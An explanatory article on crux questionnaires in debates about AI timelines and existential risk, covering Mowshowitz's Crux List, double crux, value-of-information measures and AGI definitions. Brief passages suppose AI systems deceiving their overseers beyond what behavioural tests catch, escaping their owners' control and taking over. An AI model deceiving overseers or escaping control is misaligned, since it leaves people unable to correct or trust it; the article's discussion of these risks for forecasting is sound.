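# Crux questionnaires in debates about AI timelines and risk, and how answering them can change a person's model

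## Lists of questions that divide AI forecasters

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how that will affect people. They include researchers, professional forecasters and interested amateurs, and their estimates differ by decades on the dates and by tens of percentage points on the dangers. In response, some of them have listed the questions the forecasts seem to depend on and answered them one at a time, with yes, no, "it depends" or a probability. Such a list is called a crux questionnaire. A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change a person's conclusion if they learned it.

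A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, although exact definitions differ. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, including when it is more capable than they are. A risk estimate, or "P(doom)", is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by a stated date. A person's beliefs about these matters are linked. For instance, someone who expects a very fast takeoff will usually expect less time for alignment work. Together, these beliefs make up the person's world model.

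### How far apart the forecasts lie

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after the median date.) An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group shortened its timelines slightly again later in the year.

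People who work on AI safety tend to give dates a few years later. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of risks to human survival, polled attendees that February and published 59 responses as *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with answers ranging from 2027 to 2045.

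Forecasts are later still in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. It asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Most experts expected this before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the different milestones, since replacing programmers is a narrower task than automating nine-tenths of all jobs, and a panel may be slow to agree. These differences in wording probably don't explain the whole gap.

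Risk estimates are further apart than dates, even within one fairly like-minded group. The summit's attendees put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 between 5% and 95%, with a median of 25%. Those with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), so timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Commenters on the survey noted that people who think AGI is far off seldom become AI safety leaders, so the spread among everyone who follows the subject is probably wider.

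Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement more generally in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, using forecasts from the institute's panel. Across all the questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts was uncertainty within each expert's own forecast, and about half was disagreement between experts. Most of the forecasts also implied much slower progress than the warnings from heads of AI companies that superintelligence is imminent. A list of questions could in principle help with both the uncertainty and the disagreement, since a single expert can notice which questions they cannot answer and two experts can compare their answers.

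### Mowshowitz's list

*The Crux List* (2023) is among the longest of these lists. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published it on May 31 with three companion posts. He gathered questions that he was very unsure about, or on which he had seen people strongly disagree with him, and where a change of mind could plausibly alter someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from loss of control of AGI. The list takes about half an hour to read, though he called it highly incomplete. He attributed its length to the variety of intuitions people bring to the subject and to the absence, in his view, of any compact central disagreement.

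He advised readers not to go straight through the list, but to pick the parts that concern them and stop at any question they had never considered or whose answer they had taken for granted. He was also wary of questions of the form "How likely is X, under conditions Y?", although many of his own entries take it. He argued that such questions often come from people who start with a good outcome and reason backwards to find a path to it. The last entry on the list is "What happens?", the kind of question he recommended for anyone who wants to understand a scenario rather than locate a dispute.

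Mowshowitz numbered the main questions and nested sub-questions beneath them, often with further levels below those, and added cross-references where the same point arises twice. Under "Is intelligence a big deal?", for example, one question is whether extra intelligence stops helping much somewhere around the human level. Below it is a possible reason for thinking so, the disputed claim that people above a modest level of intelligence do not earn more or live better. Further questions are whether that pattern would hold for much larger gaps in intelligence, for a great many highly intelligent minds, or for minds without human physical limits, and whether a machine would also meet the social penalties that very intelligent people may face. To answer these, a reader who began with a quick "no" has to work out the reasons for that answer.

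The first questions on the list concern what counts as a catastrophe. Mowshowitz asked whether several possible futures would qualify, including a permanent dictatorship, human lives that take place in a simulation, and an extinction that is voluntary, slow and pleasant. He also asked, "If humanity does not seek the stars, is that necessarily catastrophic?" He reported strong disagreement on most of the 20 scenarios in a Twitter thread on the subject, and thought it would be more correct to put a relative value on each future than to sort them into catastrophes and non-catastrophes. Other questions concern blame, such as whether anyone has lost control of an AGI if it causes a disaster because a person ordered it to. In *Stages of Survival*, one of the companion posts, Mowshowitz described such disputes over classification as an underappreciated source of disagreement about P(doom). Two people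 who picture the same future can report different risks because only one of them counts it as doom.

A long series of questions then deals with power. Mowshowitz asked whether people could keep their property, or some economic niche, in a world that AGIs run. He asked whether governments would try to shut down an AGI that escaped control, and how long they would tolerate switching off the internet to do it. He also asked about "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which whoever has the first AGI would prevent anyone from building another, and whether the first such step would require a surveillance state.

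Alignment takes up more room than almost any other topic, though he called that part a sampling. One of its questions is "Must alignment of such an AGI system be solved on the first try?" In another, the reader judges more than twenty reasons why an alignment plan might fail, including that human raters make systematic errors and that a capable system could deceive its overseers in ways no behavioural test would catch. He left a placeholder for countably infinite examples where the proposed solutions should go.

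On takeoff, he asked how its speed would affect races between developers and the time left for safety work, and whether speed was the right thing to ask about. His questions on timelines were mostly about overhang, which is ability that a model already has in latent form and that better prompting, further training or surrounding software could bring out without anyone training a larger model. His example was GPT-4, then the leading model. He also asked some questions about warning shots, which are early and visible failures that might alarm people. On governments, he asked whether AI would become a partisan issue, and for which side, and whether regulators would choose rules that slow the most capable systems or rules that mainly make everyday products less useful. He also asked whether states could limit the computing power used for training, and how much surveillance that would take.

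The last group of questions has little to do with AI itself. One is "Can people know things at all?" Others concern who bears the burden of proof, how far an outsider may depart from expert opinion, and whether a critic of a disaster scenario may multiply together the probabilities of all its steps. A person who assumes that things turn out fine unless someone proves otherwise will lean towards reassuring answers to nearly every earlier question. Two people who differ on that assumption could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the risk.

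### Answering the questions

Commenting on *The Crux List*, one reader raised the idea of answering every question, at least at the top level of nesting, with yes, no, "it depends" or another short phrase, without much justification. At first glance, some of the questions seemed to the reader unlikely to be key. The reader had confident views on others, but would not have been surprised to find those views unusual, and had not considered a few in much detail. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, conceded in reply that many of the questions would not be crucial to the overall picture, but defended them because people had relied on each one in arguments, or because the answer could change his own model, or both.

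People who leave out the justification can answer dozens of questions in an evening. But others can't do much with an answer of "it depends" without knowing what it depends on. No one, including the commenter, seems to have published a full set of answers.

The most direct response, *Re: The Crux List* (Zoellner, 2023), appeared a day after the list and proposed five more questions, such as whether AI favours the attacker in war and whether it concentrates power or spreads it. Zoellner half-jokingly argued that either answer would be good news. For example, concentrating power would prevent a lone madman from using AI to endanger everyone, while spreading it would prevent anyone from dominating. Zoellner's serious conclusion was that nobody can know the answers in advance, that each should shift P(doom) a great deal, and that very high and very low estimates are therefore both unjustified.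 This would follow if the answers did shift the estimate a lot, but the examples don't establish that, because both answers to each question come out as good news.

The closest thing to a completed questionnaire is *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), which the blogger Scott Alexander published three years later, on June 11, 2026, after an argument with someone who had misread his views. He wrote the questions himself, and for most of them he defined a term, gave a probability and listed arguments on either side. He defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. It might come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, though he called that effect one of the biggest blank spots in his model. A shortage of computing power from about 2028 might delay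 it.

Alexander's entries on risk refer to a "point of no return", after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thought it 20% likely that the first AIs past that point would want to. He would have said 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage. Comparing the two figures shows how much of his relative optimism depends on the extra safety work, which a single P(doom) of 20% would not reveal. He also invited readers to fill in their own numbers and promised to report the results within a few weeks, but no report seems to have appeared as of early December 2026.

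### Three uses for a list

People want different things from these lists, and a question that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

The most obvious purpose of these lists is to find out why two people disagree. Suppose one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 60%. Their answers show that both expect AGI around 2033, so their timelines can't explain the difference. But they disagree about whether alignment has to work the first time, and each says that learning the answer would change their estimate. That question is a double crux, one that two people answer differently and that is a crux for both.

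Other lists are for one person's use. In *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* (April 2024), Englander asked readers of the forum LessWrong to list the uncertainties that, if resolved, might significantly shift their own risk estimates. Such a list can include questions that a comparison between two people would miss. If both members of the pair above assume a slow takeoff, they won't discuss it, though both might revise their estimates sharply if they learned that takeoff will be fast.

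A list can also help people decide what to study. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grant-maker, planned to award $225,000 in a contest for essays that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk. Identifying a crux was one way an essay could inform the judges, according to a comment under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. More recently, The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, has collected about 39 forum posts from April 2024 to April 2026 in a searchable table, the *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer*. For each post, the table lists the crux, a candidate research question and the reason the question looks tractable.

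Unlike the other two purposes, this one also requires tractable questions. An entire forecast may depend on whether people can know anything about the future, but no study will settle that. Researchers can make more progress on what explains the gap between AI's performance on clean, well-specified tasks and its performance on messy real ones, which Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who covers AI, counts among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Experimenters have begun to measure that gap by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where the AIs must handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own.

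## What makes a question a crux

A person can test whether a question is a crux by imagining that they learn one answer, then the other, and comparing the conclusions they would reach. For example, the speed of takeoff is a crux for someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%, but would say 10% if they knew that takeoff will last decades and 40% if they knew that it will last months. It isn't a crux for someone who would say 30% in both cases, even if they find the question interesting.

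Many important questions fail this test. Whether the US economy will grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030 matters to nearly everyone in the country. But when Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people with high and low estimates of the risk from AI about this question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the median participant in each group expected the answer to make no difference to their estimate.

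A question that two people disagree about may not be a crux for either of them. Two people who disagree about raising the top rate of income tax may argue at length about whether the rich would hide their money offshore, although neither would change sides after losing that argument. Many supporting reasons aren't cruxes either. A forecaster might cite rising scores on a coding benchmark as a reason to expect AGI by 2033. If the benchmark turned out to be flawed, they might keep the date anyway, because investment, computing power and other benchmarks also support it.

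The test applies to one person's conclusion, so a question can be a crux for one forecaster and irrelevant to another. Some researchers define the term for groups instead. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts language models for factual questions that would lead forecasters to different probabilities if they disagreed on the answers. This definition excludes any question that all the forecasters answer the same way.

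A crux is also of little use if nobody can tell when it has been answered. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compares three candidate cruxes for whether the United States will have a recession within two years. The first, whether investment in AI data centres will stop growing in the next six months, is good because it is specific and bears directly on the economy. The second, whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives, is just as easy to check but less directly linked to a recession. The third, whether the economy will "show signs of weakness", sounds the most relevant, but two people could look at the same figures and give different answers.

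### Double crux

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. In 2017 Duncan Sabien, then on its staff, set out a technique called double crux for two people who disagree. In his example, one of them believes that middle school students should wear uniforms (call this belief A) and the other believes that they shouldn't. They proceed as follows:

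1. They make the disagreement precise. They define their terms, attach numbers where they can, and talk about things that someone could observe. Some disagreements disappear at this stage, which Sabien counted as a success.
2. They look for a second statement, B, on which they also disagree and which is a crux for both. Each person searches their own cruxes for ones the other is likely to reject. Here B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.
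3. They check B by imagining it settled each way, and ask themselves whether they really would change their minds about uniforms.
4. They repeat the search if B is still too vague to settle. They look for a statement C beneath it, then a D, until they reach something that they can research or test.

If the search succeeds, both people agree that students should wear uniforms if B is true and shouldn't if B is false. Sabien regarded this as progress even before anyone knows whether B is true, because the two now share a belief about how the world works and can look for evidence together. People in an ordinary argument guess at what supports their opponent's view and attack that, but in a double crux they examine their own beliefs, which they know far better.

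A and B are equivalent only for these two people, given everything else they believe, and B is useful because it is easier to check. This is a response to one reader's objection that if A is true exactly when B is true, they are equivalent, and B can't explain anything about A.

### Objections and replies

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, doubted that many beliefs depend on a single consideration. He argued that a thoughtful person's view on most contested subjects rests on many considerations of moderate weight, so losing any one of them changes little. For example, he was sceptical that God exists and considered the existence of evil a strong argument against it, but he expected to remain fairly sceptical if that argument failed. He thought a double crux would be much rarer still, since it requires two people to depend on the same consideration.

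One person's crux may not be a crux for the other. Lewis had bet money against the researcher Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, was doing good research. Losing would have substantially changed Lewis's opinion of the institute, but he thought Shulman might lose and still think well of it for other reasons.

Lewis also derived a test from the definition. If C is a crux for B in the strict sense that anyone who gave up C would have to give up B, then B can't be true unless C is, so nobody should be more confident of B than of C. A person who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and whose crux is that it would cause a recession, must be at least 90% sure that it would cause one. If they are only 60% sure, either their numbers are inconsistent or the recession is a strong consideration but not a crux. Lewis offered to bet that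 more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people who know the technique would break this rule. Similarly, someone who puts catastrophe from AI at 60% and says that it could not happen without a fast takeoff must give a fast takeoff at least a 60% chance.

Lewis's greater worry was that searching for cruxes might make people's judgement worse. He argued that experts usually agree on which considerations matter but disagree about how much weight each deserves. Two people who settle on a single crux may be giving it too much weight, and both will then become more confident. Lewis preferred a method he had seen able philosophers use. Each person offers their strongest considerations, then they rank these by how much each might change someone's confidence and discuss them in that order until time runs out.

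Sabien replied that most people don't weigh their evidence as carefully as Lewis supposed. They often have one reason that far outweighs the rest, and much of what they add afterwards is justification. Another CFAR instructor argued that many reasons can depend on a single assumption. A person has many reasons to think a dropped object accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but none of them matter if the person learns they are on the moon. So two people may accept the same evidence but disagree about whether it applies.

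After a CFAR class in which pairs practised the double crux technique for about 20 minutes, 49% of 124 participants reported finding a double crux. Those who did rated the value of their conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 for those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the technique works, because the participants had chosen to attend and rated their own conversations, and the pairs who found a double crux may have had easier disagreements. In an informal comparison at one workshop, people who learned double crux later resolved disagreements noticeably better than people who had discussed the principles of good argument. But the second group had not learned to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and that alone could account for the difference. Lewis compared CFAR's evidence to the testimonials for alternative medicine, though neither side had a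 controlled trial.

### From yes or no to a matter of degree

Some replies dropped the strict definition and treated a question as more or less of a crux depending on how far its answer would move someone. A person might have twelve reasons to order pizza, none of them decisive, and still work out which one would most change the odds of ordering it if that reason were false. Lewis answered that this was no longer double crux, only the sensible habit of discussing the most important considerations first. He may have been right about the label, but the looser definition suits risk estimates better, because someone who learns a relevant fact will usually move from, say, 25% to 20% rather than from belief to disbelief.

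Being a crux is a matter of degree, so without a cut-off every question would count. Englander set the cut-off at 5%. A proposition is a crux for a person if they give it at least a 5% chance of being true and at least a 5% chance of being false, and if their estimate of existential risk would differ by at least 5% between the two cases. The conditions on uncertainty exclude questions that could change a person's mind but are useless in practice because the person is already sure of the answer. For example, someone who favours a tax rise in the United Kingdom would drop the idea if they learned that they had imagined the country, but they have no real doubt that it exists.

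Englander also allowed a crux to be a variable, such as the year in which human-level AI arrives, in which case the person compares their estimates for an early and a late date. A combination can also be a crux, even if no single part of it would shift the estimate enough. For example, one reader replied that they were 85% confident that researchers are within three to five insights of fixing most of the weaknesses of current language models, and 92% confident that the scale of hardware in 2040 could make up for missing insights. The reader's median date for strong AI would move by a few years if the first claim were false, and could move by more than ten if both were false.

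The same reader wrote that some other surprises would make their risk estimate jump "a lot", which is hard to compare with a 5% threshold. The threshold is also harder to meet for people with low estimates. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the two estimates they would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose someone's estimate is 0.2% and they give the alarming answer at least a 5% chance. Their estimate after that answer can be at most 0.2% divided by 0.05, or 4%. So if the 5% shift means percentage points, nobody whose estimate is below 0.25% can have a crux. Many superforecasters are in that range.

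### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure without a fixed cut-off. They call the final question U, which in their case is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the candidate crux C. The value of information (VOI) is the amount by which a person expects their forecast of U to improve once they know whether C happened:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

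KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question it is

KL(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the new estimate is right, the divergence is the improvement in score that the forecaster can expect from using it instead of the old one. The VOI formula averages this improvement over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, so an event that would greatly change someone's view but has almost no chance of happening gets a low value.

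In one of two examples that Rosenberg and colleagues give, a person puts the risk at 25% and thinks a crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. With base-2 logarithms, the fall to 6.2% is worth 0.178 bits and the rise to 29.7% is worth 0.008 bits. The VOI is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.042 bits.

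That number is easier to interpret as a share of the maximum, which is the value of learning the answer to U itself. For a person who gives U a 25% probability, learning the answer would be worth 0.811 bits, so the crux is worth about 5.2% of the maximum.

In the other example, a person puts the risk at 1% and gives their crux event a 20% chance. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

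| | Person at 25% | Person at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Gap between the two estimates | 23.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Value of information | 0.042 bits | 0.0077 bits |
| Value of an oracle's answer | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Englander's threshold would admit the first question and reject the second, because a gap of 3 points is too small. But the second question removes a larger share of the person's uncertainty, and their estimate would be about eight times as high after one answer as after the other. The share of the maximum is therefore the better measure for finding which questions matter most to a sceptic. Someone with a fixed budget who wants research to move opinion by the most percentage points might still prefer the first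 question.

Dai and colleagues note that other measures can rank the same questions differently. One is the average change in the estimate, which is about 7.5 percentage points in the first example and 0.9 in the second. Another is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the crux event is when the catastrophe happens and when it doesn't. But this ratio ignores how likely the event is overall, so an event that would practically prove the catastrophe is coming gets an enormous ratio even if nobody expects to see it.

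A question's value of information (VOI) depends on a person's own probability for the crux event, so it measures how much they expect to learn, and they may be wrong. A sceptic who thinks an alarming event is nearly impossible will give the question a low VOI, even if the event would change their mind completely if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated each question's value to one side using the other side's probabilities for the event. A large difference between the two values is an opportunity for a bet, because one side expects the other to be more surprised than the other side itself expects.

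### Convergent and divergent cruxes

VOI concerns one person at a time. The value of discrimination (VOD) is for two people, and measures how much closer together they can expect to be once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues define the disagreement between Alice and Bob as the sum of two gains in score. One is what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's estimate if Bob were right, and the other is what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if Alice were right. In symbols,

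disagreement = KL(Bob, Alice) + KL(Alice, Bob)

VOD = disagreement now − [c × disagreement if C + (1 − c) × disagreement if not C]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. To find it, they turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together and take the square root.

In the example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the probability of AI doom at 60%, with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, which comes to about 1% overall. With base-10 logarithms, their current disagreement about doom is about 1.28. It will vanish if AGI arrives, because both will then say 60%, and grow to about 1.5 if AGI doesn't arrive. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise probability of AGI is 50% and the expected disagreement is roughly 0.76. The VOD is the expected reduction in disagreement,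 about 0.52, or 40% of the original.

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, since the two people expect to disagree less after learning the answer. The AGI question is a convergent crux for Alice and Bob but not a double crux. Alice would say 60% whatever the answer, so the question has no value of information for her, and only Bob would change his estimate.

When the VOD is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and the answer is expected to drive the two people further apart. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10% and the chance of an early AI disaster at 50%. The first would go up to 15% after a disaster, taking it as proof that the systems are dangerous, and down to 5% without one. The second would go down to 5% after a disaster, since governments would finally act, and up to 15% without one. They agree on the risk now, but they will end up 10 percentage points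 apart whether or not the disaster happens. The question is a crux for both of them, but they don't share the if-then statements that Sabien's method aims for.

Such questions can reveal a disagreement that matching estimates hide, though they don't help end an argument. A crux questionnaire that records only people's answers would miss this disagreement, so people also have to say which way each possible answer would shift their views.

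### Looking for informative questions

Researchers can compare ways of finding cruxes by measuring how informative the resulting cruxes are. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested interviews as a way of finding them in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branching point is an event that may or may not happen, and each branch ends in a revised probability for the final outcome. In this study, the outcome was human extinction from AI by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

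The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, and that would raise their estimate a lot. When an interviewee already thought extinction very likely, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower the estimate instead. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive a $1,000 prize. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with explicit rules for deciding the answer.

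For comparison, the team took ten AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mostly for how many people had forecast on them. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a similar record, first spent about a minute on each interview question, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and the ten from the platforms, though one forecaster didn't answer all of them.

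Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The best interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, which scored 6.34% of the maximum VOI. The second best, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would shut many people in some country out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030. The best platform question was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, which scored 0.28%. Two popular questions, about AI-made films and about language models playing chess,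 scored 0.00%. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users choose questions that interest them and nobody had selected the questions as signs of extinction.

The team also put some of the questions to 11 experts, whose average estimate of the risk was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070. It was worth 14.71% of the maximum to them and 0.37% to the superforecasters. Whether pathogens that could cause extinction would be feasible by 2030 ranked fourth for the superforecasters and twelfth of 13 for the experts. These rankings suggest that a single list of cruxes would serve one group better than the other, but they come from very few people.

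Only four to six experts answered each question, so a single high rating could put a question near the top. Every question also had at least one respondent who expected to learn little or nothing from it. The experts were nearly all worried about AI and the superforecasters were all sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of being worried. Scores from the quick first round predicted the later ratings poorly. A question about AI systems that make purchases on their own, which the team had picked at random from that round's low scorers, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

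The forecasts are another weakness. McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how accurate people are when they forecast decades ahead or assume that some other event has happened. At first, the forecasters often gave logically impossible answers, such as a higher probability that extinction and the crux event would both happen than that extinction would happen at all. And a value of information is only a prediction about the forecaster's own future opinion. The team suggested checking from 2030, when some of the answers will be known, whether people revise their estimates as they said they would.

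The direction of an update can be hard to explain. If AI systems shut people out of public life by 2030, the experts would consider extinction more than twice as likely as if that didn't happen. A reader of the study's summary asked why, since such a warning might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the sample was very small, and that such an event might provoke a weaker reaction than deaths would. In the institute's separate study of disagreement, a group concerned about AI risk, which included many of the same people, expected to lower its estimates after a series of disasters that killed people or did great damage.

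Interviews, question writing and long surveys take a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do part of it. Dai and colleagues have since tested how well language models find cruxes. They gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with recent news articles, and for each question asked for one crux that would have an answer within 30 days. They then compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after each answer arrived. This method measures how far beliefs moved without asking people to predict their own reactions.

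More capable models found more informative cruxes, and the value of their cruxes correlated at 0.90 with independent measures of capability. But even GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did little better than a baseline that used random timing. All three developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. The method is harder to apply to existential risk because it needs an active market on the final question, and nobody could collect winnings from a bet that humanity will be extinct by 2100.

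## Definitions and capability thresholds

Two forecasters can expect the same events and still give different dates for AGI. Suppose both think AI will outperform the best scientists in 2029 and do nearly every job better than people in 2036. If one of them uses "AGI" for the 2029 system and the other for the 2036 system, their timelines differ by seven years. They would not find a double crux, because they agree about what will happen. Risk estimates can differ for the same reason when people use "catastrophe" or "loss of control" for different outcomes.

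### Four definitions of AGI

Some people use "AGI" for AI that does STEM research better than the best human scientists. Others mean AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, AI that can continue its own development without human research, or AI that could defeat humanity in a conflict.

A company could release a system in 2030 that outperforms leading scientists in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, but is weaker at AI research. It would run AI experiments faster than anyone, but human researchers would still supply most of the new ideas, and progress would stall without them. The system would do most office work well, but it couldn't wire a house, nurse a patient or look after small children. It would run in three data centres, and its owner could cut the power to all of them.

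| Definition of AGI | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best scientists at STEM research | Yes, unless one weak field disqualifies it | It leads in every field except AI research |
| Better than people in over 95% of economically relevant domains | No | Care work and skilled manual trades make up more than 5% of domains |
| Able to continue its own development without human research | No | It depends on people for new ideas |
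| Able to defeat humanity | Almost certainly not | Its owner can switch it off |

People who agreed on every fact about this system could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. They also couldn't convert a date from one definition to another by adding a fixed number of years, because different systems might meet the definitions in a different order. For example, a program that improved itself without help but was very bad at chemistry and sales would at first meet only the definition about self-development.

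Commenters on *The Crux List* debated whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. One had noticed that people on the forum used the term in two ways. Some meant a machine that can reason about a wide variety of problems, including new ones, and learn new things, while others meant a machine capable of wiping out all humans. The commenter thought GPT-4 more or less met the first definition already but was nowhere near meeting the second. In the commenter's view, people could manage with a rough idea of intelligence, much as they once talked about fire without knowing what it was, but they needed a sharper definition of AGI.

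Another reader proposed the self-development definition, under which AGI arrives when humans have finished their part of the research and the system needs only time and a maintained data centre to become superintelligent. GPT-4 did not qualify because it would never improve without further human research. The reader considered this the relevant threshold for policy, since a system could reach it well before it was able to wipe anyone out.

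A third reader objected that the definition ignored speed, and imagined a system with a rating like a chess player's, based on how often it chooses the better action. The system starts 1,000 points below the average person. It gains its first 100 points in a week, but each further 100 points takes five times as long as the last. In principle it will reach any level of ability, but it would need nearly 47,000 years to catch up with the average person. The reader who had proposed the definition conceded that even natural selection would be an AGI under its wording, and added a time limit. Within a few years, the system should discover the theoretical science that people without AI or supercomputers would have reached by the year 3000.

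### Catastrophe and loss of control

Terms for the danger are no more precise. The survey of AI safety leaders counted permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction, while McCaslin and colleagues counted only extinction. The AI company Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately avoids the specific thresholds found in laws such as California's SB 53.

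Three hard cases from *The Crux List* show how much depends on the choice of definition.

A small group could use obedient AGIs to set up a permanent dictatorship. Billions of people would live on, so this would not be extinction. It would count as permanent human disempowerment if most people losing power is enough, but not if every human has to lose it, since the rulers are human too. In one sense nobody would have lost control of the AGIs, because they obey their owners.

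In a voluntary, slow extinction, people stop having children over several centuries, and the last of them die comfortably. Someone who values the survival of humanity will probably call this a catastrophe, while someone who mainly wants people to get what they choose may not. Neither would include it in an estimate of extinction by 2100, because billions of people would still be alive then. Mowshowitz also listed a version in which people make this choice out of despair, because AGIs run the world and human lives have lost their meaning. That version looks more like a loss of control, even though no AGI harms anyone.

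In one scenario, several AGIs compete for resources, and each has an owner who could stop it at any moment. They compete so efficiently that their combined side effects, such as pollution, make the planet uninhabitable. This is extinction on any definition, but no AGI has escaped its owner's control, and people may disagree about whether humanity lost control of anything except its own economy.

The definition of doom can greatly change a person's risk estimate. Suppose two people both give a 4% chance to dictatorship, 3% to voluntary extinction, 5% to ruinous competition and 8% to a takeover by an AGI that escapes its owners, and treat these outcomes as mutually exclusive. If one counts all four as doom and the other counts only the takeover, the first will report a 20% chance of doom and the second 8%.

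### A test for verbal disputes

Philosophers call a disagreement of this kind a verbal dispute. William James gave the example of a man walking around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, to its right, behind it and to its left. The argument ends once people separate the two meanings.

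The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), turned this into a test that doesn't require anyone to define the word:

1. The two people stop using the disputed word, along with any obvious synonyms.
2. They try to state, in the words that remain, something that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find such a claim, at least part of their dispute is about the world, and they can argue about that claim instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

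Suppose Ana expects AGI by 2030 and Ben doesn't expect it before 2040. Asked to avoid the term "AGI", Ana might say that AI will outdo the best scientists by 2030 but won't replace electricians for another decade. If Ben agrees with both statements and all her other predictions, they have the same timeline. But if Ben thinks AI will still be poor at science in 2030, they have found a real disagreement.

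Chalmers also describes a shortcut for disputes about what something is. Ana and Ben replace "AGI" with two terms, AGI₁ for AI that outperforms the best scientists and AGI₂ for AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains. Each then gives a date for both.

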